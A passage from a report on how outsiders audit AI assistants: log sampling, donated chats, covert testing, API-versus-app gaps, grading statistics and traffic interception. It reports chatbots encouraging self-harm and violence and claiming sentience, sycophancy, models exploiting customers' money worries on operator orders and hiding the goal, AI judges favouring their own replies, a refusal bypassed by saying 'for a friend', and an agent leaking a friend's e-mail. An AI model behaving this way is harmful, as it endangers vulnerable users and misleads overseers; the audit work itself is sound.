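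OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it publishes neither its false-alarm rate nor the share of unsafe conversations it misses. If nobody checked or corrected the flags, its figures would be reliable only if the classifier were extremely accurate. A classifier with a specificity of 99.85% per user would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them were suicidal. False alarms also accumulate over a person's messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. OpenAI probably removed some of these errors, but it does not explain how in the post, so an outsider cannot tell whether its 0.15% figure is too high or too low.

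### Reading a sample by hand

Trained people can read some of the conversations and decide which are real cases. This measures the classifier's errors on the same traffic instead of relying on an assumption about them.

In a simple random sample of 9,000 from the million conversations, readers should find about nine real cases, but could easily find five or fourteen by chance. A stratified sample makes better use of the same effort. The company sorts the conversations into bands by classifier score, draws a random sample from each, and reads a larger share of the bands where it expects more cases. It then multiplies the share of real cases in each sample by the size of the band. In this invented example, most of the 100 cases that the classifier missed scored just below its threshold.

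| Band | Conversations | Read by people | Real cases found | Estimated cases in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 1,000 | 83 | 904 |
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 90 |
| All others | 939,110 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 994, very close to the true 1,000. The two upper bands establish the lower limit fairly well, at about 800, but the upper limit is much less certain. If readers find no cases in 3,000 conversations from the lowest band, the true rate there could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean another 939 cases. Finding none in 30,000 conversations would reduce that to 94. A company that checks only its flagged conversations should therefore report its estimate as a minimum.

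In this example, staff read 9,000 private conversations instead of a million. An operator might restrict the reading to users who have agreed to it, but the sample would not be random, because people who agree may talk about different things from those who don't.

Human readers also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Anyone who publishes a rate for a question that hard should also publish how much the readers agreed.

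### Conversations that users donate

Outsiders can ask users for whole conversations. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The users or their families provided the logs. Some participants responded to a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred several more. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

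The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as "expresses suicidal thoughts" for users and "claims to be sentient" for chatbots. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority of the human readers 77.9% of the time, and agreed with the readers almost as well as the readers agreed with one another.

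For the two most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Without that check, the count of violent messages would have been 62% too high. Gemini was much less reliable for violent thoughts than for suicidal thoughts in the same logs, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how reliable a classifier is for any particular behaviour. The team did not search all the unflagged messages for cases that Gemini had missed, so both counts are minimums.

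In these logs, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Neither figure measures how common delusions are among chatbot users, because the researchers recruited people who had suffered harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. People who came to no harm or are still convinced by their chatbot are unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

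Donated logs are much better at showing how a conversation develops. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side. Moore and colleagues leave open whether the chatbot's affection kept people talking, or whether people who were already deeply attached both talked longer and drew more affection from the chatbot.

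When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in others. The 17% is probably an error, because 16.7% is the paper's figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.

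The researchers could not tell which model had answered nine of the 19 people. An operator's log with a field for the model would have recorded this. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful conversations with independent researchers, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm. The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually let vetted researchers request some of this data.

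### WildChat and other public collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. The resulting public dataset contains a million conversations, each with its time, the user's country and state, and a hashed version of their IP address. The first version covers April 2023 to May 2024.

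WildChat's users reached the GPT models through a page on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, rather than through OpenAI's own app. They knew researchers were recording their conversations, so someone with an embarrassing medical question had good reason to ask it elsewhere.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found that the mix of tasks in WildChat differed greatly from Claude's. A large share of WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The team also analysed LMSYS-Chat-1M, another million conversations, many of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. More of those users were testing what the models could do or would refuse. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) prefers WildChat for studying how people's habits develop, because LMSYS-Chat-1M holds less information about each conversation.

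A later version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily traffic, apparently not from ordinary conversation, so it used only data from before September 2024. The study links conversations by hashed IP address, which is a poor substitute for an account because two people in one household can share an address and one person's address can change. Even after the study removed 677,000 conversations, the remaining 2.5 million came from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 conversations each. An auditor could hardly use these data to see whether an assistant becomes more flattering over months with the same person.

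Researchers then narrow the data further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studied 100,000 English WildChat conversations, after excluding explicit ones and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Those exclusions suit a study of ordinary failures, but they make the sample a poor place to look for sexual or manipulative replies, because many of them have been removed.

Public collections of conversations let anyone check a published result or try out a method, which operators' private figures don't allow. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* first analysed Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations that could not be released, then repeated the analysis on WildChat so that others could reproduce it. A later section covers how well WildChat represents production traffic.

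### What the log shows in Raine v. OpenAI

One person's log can be strong evidence about that person's case. Adam Raine, after whom Adam's Law is named, was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices, and sued OpenAI. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for conversations about self-harm in the months before he died (Ostrovsky, 2025).

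Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet the systems never stopped a conversation. According to the complaint, they scored the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, at 0% for self-harm.

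If these numbers are right, a system that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 94% of the flagged messages. The photograph suggests that a classifier judging one item at a time can also miss a meaning that would be obvious to someone who had read the whole conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system sometimes failed to block messages because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

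The complaint doesn't give enough support for its allegations about the scores. It attributes them to OpenAI's own monitoring, but the passage that lists them doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. If OpenAI's systems recorded the scores at the time, the scores show what the company could have known while Adam was alive. But someone may have produced them afterwards by running the saved messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool, in which case they show only what that tool, possibly in a newer version, would have reported. A log entry with the score, the time and the classifier's version would establish where the scores came from.

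Counting how often a word appears can also mislead. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before using it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal because, the company said, the family had quoted only selected chats.

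Both sides rely on the same conversations. The log can establish what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT replied, and probably how often it referred him to help, but not whether he would have lived if the replies had been different. A court has to judge that from other evidence as well, such as his medical history and the testimony of people who knew him. While the transcripts stay sealed, the public cannot check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

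On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep a school shooter's ChatGPT conversations under seal, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, and British Columbia and others brought lawsuits over the shooting. Corley allowed OpenAI to withhold only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and set 8 December as the date for filing the rest of the complaints publicly without redactions.

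OpenAI closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 for violent content, but judged that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk, its threshold for telling the police. The attacker later opened a second account. Now that the complaints are unsealed, outsiders should be able to compare at least some of the conversations with that threshold.

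## Testing the product as an ordinary user

Anyone can open an account and talk to an assistant, though few outsiders will read the operator's logs. Consumer groups have long checked shops and banks by sending in customers who don't say they are testing, and the same method works on an assistant. Testers don't need permission to begin, although they may be breaking the operator's terms of service.

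### Six steps of a covert test

If an operator claims that its assistant never tells people to stop a prescribed medicine without medical advice, a consumer group could test the claim in six steps.

1. Choose the claim. The group writes down what counts as a failure before the first conversation. "The assistant is unsafe" is too vague. "It tells a user that she can stop a beta blocker, and does not mention a doctor or pharmacist" is something two people can check. Fixing the definition early also keeps the group from picking whichever one gives the worst headline.
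2. Create the accounts. The plan, country, language and stated age should match the users whom the claim concerns. Testing a child's account may take more than a false birthday. From July 2027, operators covered by Adam's Law will learn a user's age mainly from the device's operating system or app store, so the tester will probably need a phone set up for a child.
3. Write personas and scripts. A persona is a set of facts about the invented user, who might be 58, tired and wary of doctors. The script has her ask casually, then say that she feels well, then add that her doctor is away. The group also needs control scripts, such as one about stopping a vitamin, to catch an assistant that passes only because it sends everybody to a doctor.
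4. Repeat the runs. Each run starts in a new chat, and the tester deletes any memory that the last run left behind. Otherwise the second run tests an assistant that already has the question on file.
5. Grade blind. The graders see the conversation but not the name of the assistant or the result that the group expects. At least two people grade a share of the same conversations, and the group publishes how often they agreed.
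6. Record the date and version. The tester notes the time, plan, settings and any model name on display. She also records the screen, because a reply can change while the user is reading it.

### The app or the API

Typing every message into an app is slow, so a tester can write software that operates the app's website instead. Sending messages to the underlying model through the API is even easier, but it bypasses much of the product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a Stanford study from September 2026, measures how much difference this makes.

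The researchers put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both on the website and through the closest matching API. The benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, factual reliability, social bias and sycophancy. Each version received each question five times on the website and five times through the API, always in a new chat with memory switched off. The software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to fall between the website and API runs.

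All seven versions scored higher through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but the gaps on some measures were much larger. The sycophancy test used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, each paired with a rewritten version that reversed the moral roles. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is being sycophantic. On this test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than on the website, and the fast mode of Gemini 3 Flash did 19 points better. Anyone who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how sycophantic those two products were.

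Testing through the API or on the website can also change which model scores higher. On the social-bias questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% through the API and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5%, but on the website GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 90.8% and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9%.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added system prompts circulated online, which made the API's replies vary from run to run about as much as the website's. But the average gap in scores, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not close the gap either.

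The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API used the same version of a model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. They used paid accounts, including Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells to businesses, so free users may get different responses. They also tested with memory off and asked single questions instead of holding conversations, which left out two of the things that most distinguish an app from an API. The gap may well be larger in ordinary use.

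A tester who can't automate the app can build a copy of it from the same model and an extracted system prompt. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* tried this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers also tested the real Rufus, typing 720 questions in six varieties of English into Amazon's phone app by hand. Speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions about products wrong (69%), compared with 6 of 108 (6%) that kept the verb.

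The researchers made the copy by giving GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that somebody had posted online as Rufus's. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a reply expressed uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated chatbots that each gave an unsure reply 5% of the time, at random, would agree in 90.5% of cases. The copy also had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so the researchers could not check whether its answers about products were right, and a test of the copy alone would have missed the failure with "is".

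### Posing as a vulnerable user

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, opened three ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The group's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT produced a suicide plan within 65 minutes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, which makes the examples more credible. It found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before going on to detailed, personal advice (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

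The group's best-known figure, that 53% of ChatGPT's replies were harmful, comes from a test separate from the three accounts. The researchers sent their 60 prompts through the API, 20 times each, and graded the 1,200 replies. API requests don't come from a child's account and may not pass through the app's filters. The prompts were also all about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and the researchers found they could get round a refusal by saying the request was "for a friend". The 53% therefore describes how a model answered 60 chosen prompts, not how often teenagers' conversations go wrong.

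A later test with CNN used accounts on ten products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Replika. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a sample of more than 700 replies to testers posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten products helped plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. This is better evidence about the products than the 53% figure, but it covers only users who ask for help with violence.

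Human testers tire and improvise differently each time. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play the user instead. They combined five conditions, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan, to make 30 profiles. They ran each profile three times against each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

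The worst scores came in conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Grok 4 did worst and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Scores got worse as conversations went on, which a test of single questions would have missed. Control conversations, in which a psychologically healthy user pursued the same six aims, produced significantly lower scores.

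The audit tested the models through an API, so it missed whatever the apps add. It also can't show how often these failures happen to real users, because the simulated user had instructions to draw out a failure and could stop once it had one, while most people in distress are not trying to make the assistant fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their result a "risk floor", a fair term for the kinds of failure that exist but a misleading one if it means a minimum frequency. One of the two lead researchers works for Microsoft, which also paid for the human ratings that the team used to check its scores. Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine systems tested.

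The team found no conversation in which a model recognised the audit, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

### Who grades the replies

Grading is hard to do reliably. When 27 doctors rated some of the simulated exchanges, the correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between the AI judge's ratings and a doctor's was 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That may be true, but it is a low standard given how little the doctors agreed. Few of the doctors reported a specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist.

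An AI judge can also favour its own replies. When four of the audited models graded the conversations, each was more lenient towards its own. In the main audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, another Claude model graded the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best (lowest) score, 1.02. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That would still have been the lowest, but the team retested only this model, so its new score and the other models' scores come from different judges.

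*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has the most careful blind grading of any large test of consumer products. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The organisers based the questions on what audiences search for and did not select them for difficulty. With the assistants' names removed, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

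The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mostly because of missing or wrong sources, and the other three assistants had between 30% and 37%. The journalists were not told which assistant wrote each answer, so they could not mark Gemini down for its reputation, though some may have recognized an assistant by its style.

The 45% figure is less reliable than the ranking, because the test conditions differed from ordinary use. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. Many broadcasters also lifted the blocks that normally keep AI assistants off their websites. These conditions affect the ranking less because they were the same for all four assistants. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over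 how AI companies use their work.

### Tracing a sales pitch to the operator

Even a fair and accurate grade does not show why the assistant gave a reply. This matters most when a company may have told its assistant to sell something.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied this with invented companies. In one case, an airline customer can take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is very tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 runs. When instructed to promote the voucher, it strongly suggested the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

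The team repeated this across 540 scenarios and 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. For each scenario, they identified the option the model preferred, then told it to sell the other. Fourteen of the 15 models complied, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the chosen option rose from 13.9% without a sales goal to 54.1% with one. GPT-6.1-sol, the one model that did not comply, pushed it in 2.1% of replies or less.

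A small model the team trained for this distinguished replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, or 83% if it also had the customer's message. Guessing would give 50%. General-purpose models without that training reached at most 62%.

Working out whether the operator had ordered the pitch was much harder. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal, the detector scored between 53 and 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detector on examples of hidden goals raised its score on the closed models from 53 to 84, but a real tester does not know how an operator worded the instructions.

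The study used single exchanges in English with invented customers, so it cannot be used to estimate how many real companies do this. But its method is useful for testing live websites. The messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." A tester can send similar pairs to a company's assistant. If the message about tight money reliably draws a harder sell, the assistant is targeting people who are short of money, whoever is responsible for that behavior.

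To blame the operator, she would need to compare the assistant with the same model without the operator's instructions. She may not know which model that is, and the Stanford results suggest that the two could differ for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting such assistants could make operators register their sales goals, so that she could look them up instead of inferring them.

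### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the consumer group holds 300 conversations about stopping a medicine and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the group can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. For any large number n of conversations without a failure, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

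An assistant that passes 300 tests could therefore still fail one user in a hundred. The group would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the operators. At that pace, 30,000 single questions would take 25 days of continuous testing, and whole conversations would take far longer.

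The rule also holds only if the graders notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.25% after 300 clean grades. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the scripts. If no script mentions a user who has already halved her dose, the test doesn't measure how the assistant responds to such a user.

Conversations that repeat one script 300 times are not independent. The wording, persona and medicine are the same each time, so a model that answers safely once will probably do so again. The group would learn a lot about that one question but almost nothing about the others users ask.

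Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs of each script and r is the correlation between runs. In the mental-health audit the correlation was 0.75. The table uses that correlation for a test of 300 conversations with no failures.

| Design | Equivalent independent conversations | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
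| 300 scripts, one run each | 300 | 1% |
| 100 scripts, three runs each | 120 | 2.5% |
| 30 scripts, ten runs each | 39 | About 8% |
| One script, 300 runs | About 1 | No useful limit |

The 0.75 comes from scores on a ten-point scale across nine models, so a tester should estimate her own figure from a pilot. Some repetition still helps her distinguish a fault that occurs every time from one that occurs once in ten runs. But after three to five runs, she usually learns more from a new script than from another repeat.

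The same problem affects the 53% figure for ChatGPT. If the model had answered each of the 60 prompts the same way all 20 times, the 1,200 replies would hold no more information than 60. The margin of error would then be about 13 points either way rather than 3, even if the prompts had been a random sample of what troubled teenagers ask. The broadcasters' 2,709 answers also came from just 30 shared questions. Not counting sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 9% for a question about the World Cup to 48% for one about a trade war, so a different set of questions could have changed the headline figure a lot.

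### Accounts with a past and products that change

A test from a new account is easier to repeat but less like real use. A user who asks about her medicine may have told the assistant earlier that she hates seeing doctors, and the assistant may have saved that. A tester can build up a similar history by chatting from an account for several weeks, then run the same scripts from both that account and a new one. The difference between the results will suggest how much the history matters.

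She could also ask volunteers to enter the script into their own accounts. This would show how the assistant personalises its replies to real users, but the volunteers would have to share those replies, which may reveal things about them. The assistant may also save the invented question and refer to it in later conversations.

Operators can change a product during a test without telling anyone. If the group runs its depressed persona in the first week and its healthy one in the second, an update in between will look like a difference between the personas. Running every persona every day, in random order, avoids this. The group can also ask the same few questions each morning and watch for a sudden change in the answers. A later section covers statistical methods for detecting such a change.

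Results also go out of date between the test and the report. The broadcasters collected answers in May and June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default. By 16 October, shortly before they published, it ran on GPT-5. The EBU acknowledges the problem and wants faster and more regular tests. A published rate describes the product as it was on the test dates, so the report should give those dates next to the rate.

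### Terms of service and protection for testers

A covert tester will often break the operator's terms, which may forbid automating the website, giving false personal details or trying to extract the system prompt. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* warns that researchers who repeat its work may face legal barriers. The paper's testing tool has been released with advice to comply with the applicable terms, but some services' terms may forbid using it at all.

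In the United States, breaking a website's terms is mainly a matter of contract. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to open false accounts on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal judge concluded that breaching the sites' terms would not in itself be a crime under the main anti-hacking law. But the operator can still sue, or close the account, which ends the test. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, alleging among other things that it had broken the site's terms by collecting data. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. By then the group had spent eight months defending itself, and a university researcher with no legal budget might well have given up sooner.

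*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith, or suspend their accounts for the testing. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies. Legislation would protect testers better, because a company can withdraw its promise when a test embarrasses it.

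Operators have reasons to resist such tests, including privacy. Facebook cited privacy in 2021 when it closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. The privacy argument is weaker for a covert test of an assistant, because the conversation involves only the tester and an invented person.

Abuse is a more serious concern. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and an operator that has promised not to suspend researchers would have to work out who is lying. Testing can also do harm by accident. A tester posing as a suicidal teenager might trigger an alert to staff or the police and take up time that a real child needs. Invented crises would also inflate the operator's counts of users in distress.

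A tester could meet some of these objections by registering her accounts and scripts in advance with a university or regulator, which would keep them secret from the operator until the test was over. The university or regulator could refuse a dangerous script or require the tester to stop before a conversation triggered an emergency call. Afterwards, the operator could remove the invented users from its statistics and compare its own logs of those conversations with the tester's recordings, if it had not yet deleted the logs.

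## Measuring what an assistant sends and does

A covert tester's screen recording shows the assistant's replies, but not what the app sent to other companies while she typed or what the assistant did in her e-mail or calendar before it answered. She can find out what the app sent by recording the network traffic of a device she controls, and what the assistant did by comparing her accounts before and after a task.

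### Intercepting the traffic

Suppose the maker of a companion app promises in its privacy policy never to share conversations with advertisers. A tester can check this in five steps.

1. Prepare a clean device. She resets a phone or laptop, installs only the app and opens a new account. She also records the device for a few days while nobody uses it, to learn what it sends anyway.
2. Install an intercepting proxy. Apps normally encrypt their traffic, so an observer on the network sees only where it goes and how much there is. The proxy is a program that sits between the device and the internet. Once the tester has told the device to trust the proxy's certificate, the device encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts and records the data, encrypts it again and passes it on.
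3. Plant unique data. She gives the account an e-mail address that she uses nowhere else, and mentions an invented medicine, "Veltranox", in the chat. If that word turns up in traffic to an advertising company, it came from this conversation.
4. Search for the data in disguise. An app may send a hash of the e-mail address instead of the address, and an advertiser that already knows the address can compute the same hash and recognise the user. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, therefore searched for each item in several encodings and under eleven hash functions.
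5. Compare the result with the policy. For each item she notes who received it and which sentence of the policy covers that. If the policy allows sharing with "service providers", an analytics company may qualify, so finding the word in the traffic does not by itself prove a breach.

### Smart speakers that woke by mistake

Researchers used such methods on voice assistants before chatbots became common. A smart speaker listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and is supposed to send audio to its maker only after hearing it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television to seven speakers and watched for three signs that a speaker had activated by mistake: its light, a burst of outgoing traffic, and an entry in the list of recordings that Amazon and Google show their users.

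The paper's headline rate of 0.95 false starts an hour comes from one speaker and one series, *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the worst speakers averaged about 0.4 an hour, according to the web summary by Dubois and colleagues. They found no evidence of constant recording. Most false starts occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs with the same audio, so playing a recording once without a false start is weak evidence that it won't cause one.

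The team could not decrypt the audio, so it measured the volume of traffic. During a week of idling, an Echo Dot's traffic to Amazon's voice server peaked at 8.9 kilobytes a second. When someone asked the speaker a question, traffic peaked at 15.5 or more. The team set a threshold halfway between the two, at 12.2, and counted any traffic above it as audio. On the Echo Dots, this method and the camera agreed on about 95% to 98% of false starts. The method failed on Apple's HomePod, whose background traffic reached 146 kilobytes a second, while a question could produce a peak of only 7.

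The camera and the makers' lists agreed in at least 96% of cases. But four times a speaker lit up with no matching entry in the list, and in three of those cases the traffic suggested that it had sent audio. An auditor with only the company's list would have missed all four. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) used another independent signal, from light sensors attached to the indicator lights of 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber.

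### Ten browser assistants on twenty websites

AI browser assistants are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. They can access whatever the user has open, which is far more than a speaker can hear. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular Chrome assistants with an intercepting proxy. They opened ten public and ten private websites with each assistant, using their own accounts for the private ones, which included a health portal, a bank and a messaging service. On every site they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question.

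Nine of the ten assistants produced their replies through the company's own server. Most of these had to send a page's text there to write the summary the researchers had asked for. Some assistants collected or shared more than that. Merlin collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's website, and sent the user's questions to Google Analytics. Sider sent identifiers for the user and the chat to Google Analytics. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, another analytics service.

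Two assistants handled private pages more carefully. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and its server then tried to fetch the page, which fails if the page requires a login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. The audit found no sign that any of the ten assistants tracked clicks or scrolling when the user was not using it.

Some companies' statements conflicted with the data their extensions sent. Harpa stated on its Chrome Web Store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", yet its extension collected full health records, student records and private messages. Harpa's data labels in the same store contradicted that statement by listing website content as collected. Perplexity declared on its label that it collected no data, but its extension sent page addresses and questions to its server. An auditor should therefore compare the traffic with every statement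 a company makes, not just the privacy policy.

Vekaria and colleagues also call the collection of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. This is doubtful because HIPAA mainly binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, and a patient installed these extensions herself.

To find out whether the assistants built profiles of their users, the researchers planted facts about a rich man in his thirties from southern California who loved horses. They then opened a new tab and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich. Four assistants, including Sider and Monica, answered as if they knew him. But Sider and Monica also said yes to the questions about his age and love of horses in a control run, when the researchers had told them nothing, so those answers are not evidence of memory. Their answers about his home, sex and wealth are better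 evidence, because both assistants answered no to those questions in the control run.

### Tracking on the chatbots' own websites

In April 2026 Jazlan and colleagues applied the method to the websites of 20 chatbots. They typed the prompt "pregnancy test near me" into each and found that 17 shared some information with at least one outside company.

Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the prompt and the reply as readable text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see so that a website's owner can replay their visits. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which normally does not reveal what the user wrote but lets the recipient link other data to that chat. Claude's website put a keyword from the prompt into the page title, and a customer-support tool on the page sent the title to its maker, Intercom. Seven of the chatbots offered private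 modes, which substantially reduced the sharing.

Gemini was one of the three sites that contacted no outside company, but it did send the page title to Google Analytics. The researchers did not count this as sharing because Google owns both. Counting only outside recipients therefore makes companies with their own advertising and analytics businesses look better. It can also miss data that reaches an outside company through the assistant's own server. ChatGPT's website sent data with fields used by two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address at chatgpt.com. The researchers could not see whether OpenAI's server then forwarded any of it.

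The results come from one session per chatbot in Chrome, which has fewer built-in protections against tracking than Safari or Firefox. Operators can remove trackers quickly, so the list of 17 may already be out of date. It is still good evidence that a user's conversation can leave the operator's control before anyone at the company reviews the logs.

### AudAgent and the privacy policy as a set of rules

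Comparing traffic with a policy by hand is slow, and an agent that uses several tools may send data to a new company at every step. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a program that makes the comparison while the agent runs.

AudAgent first has four language models read the privacy policy separately. For each type of data, they extract how the company collects it, why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the items that enough of the models agree on. While the agent works, a program on the user's device detects personal data, such as an e-mail address, in the agent's messages, and AudAgent checks each instance against the extracted rules. It can warn the user or block the message.

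Zheng and colleagues calculate how much the voting helps. If each of M models judges an item correctly with probability a, and m of them vote to include it, the chance that it belongs in the policy is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − a) ÷ a)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three vote in favour, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25²), or about 94%. The formula assumes that the models make mistakes independently. Models trained on similar text will often misread the same vague sentence in the same way, so the true figure is probably lower.

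In a demonstration, a user asked an agent running on Claude to find more contact details for a friend, Bob, but had set a rule against giving personal e-mail addresses to outside tools. The agent put Bob's address into a web search, and AudAgent flagged it.

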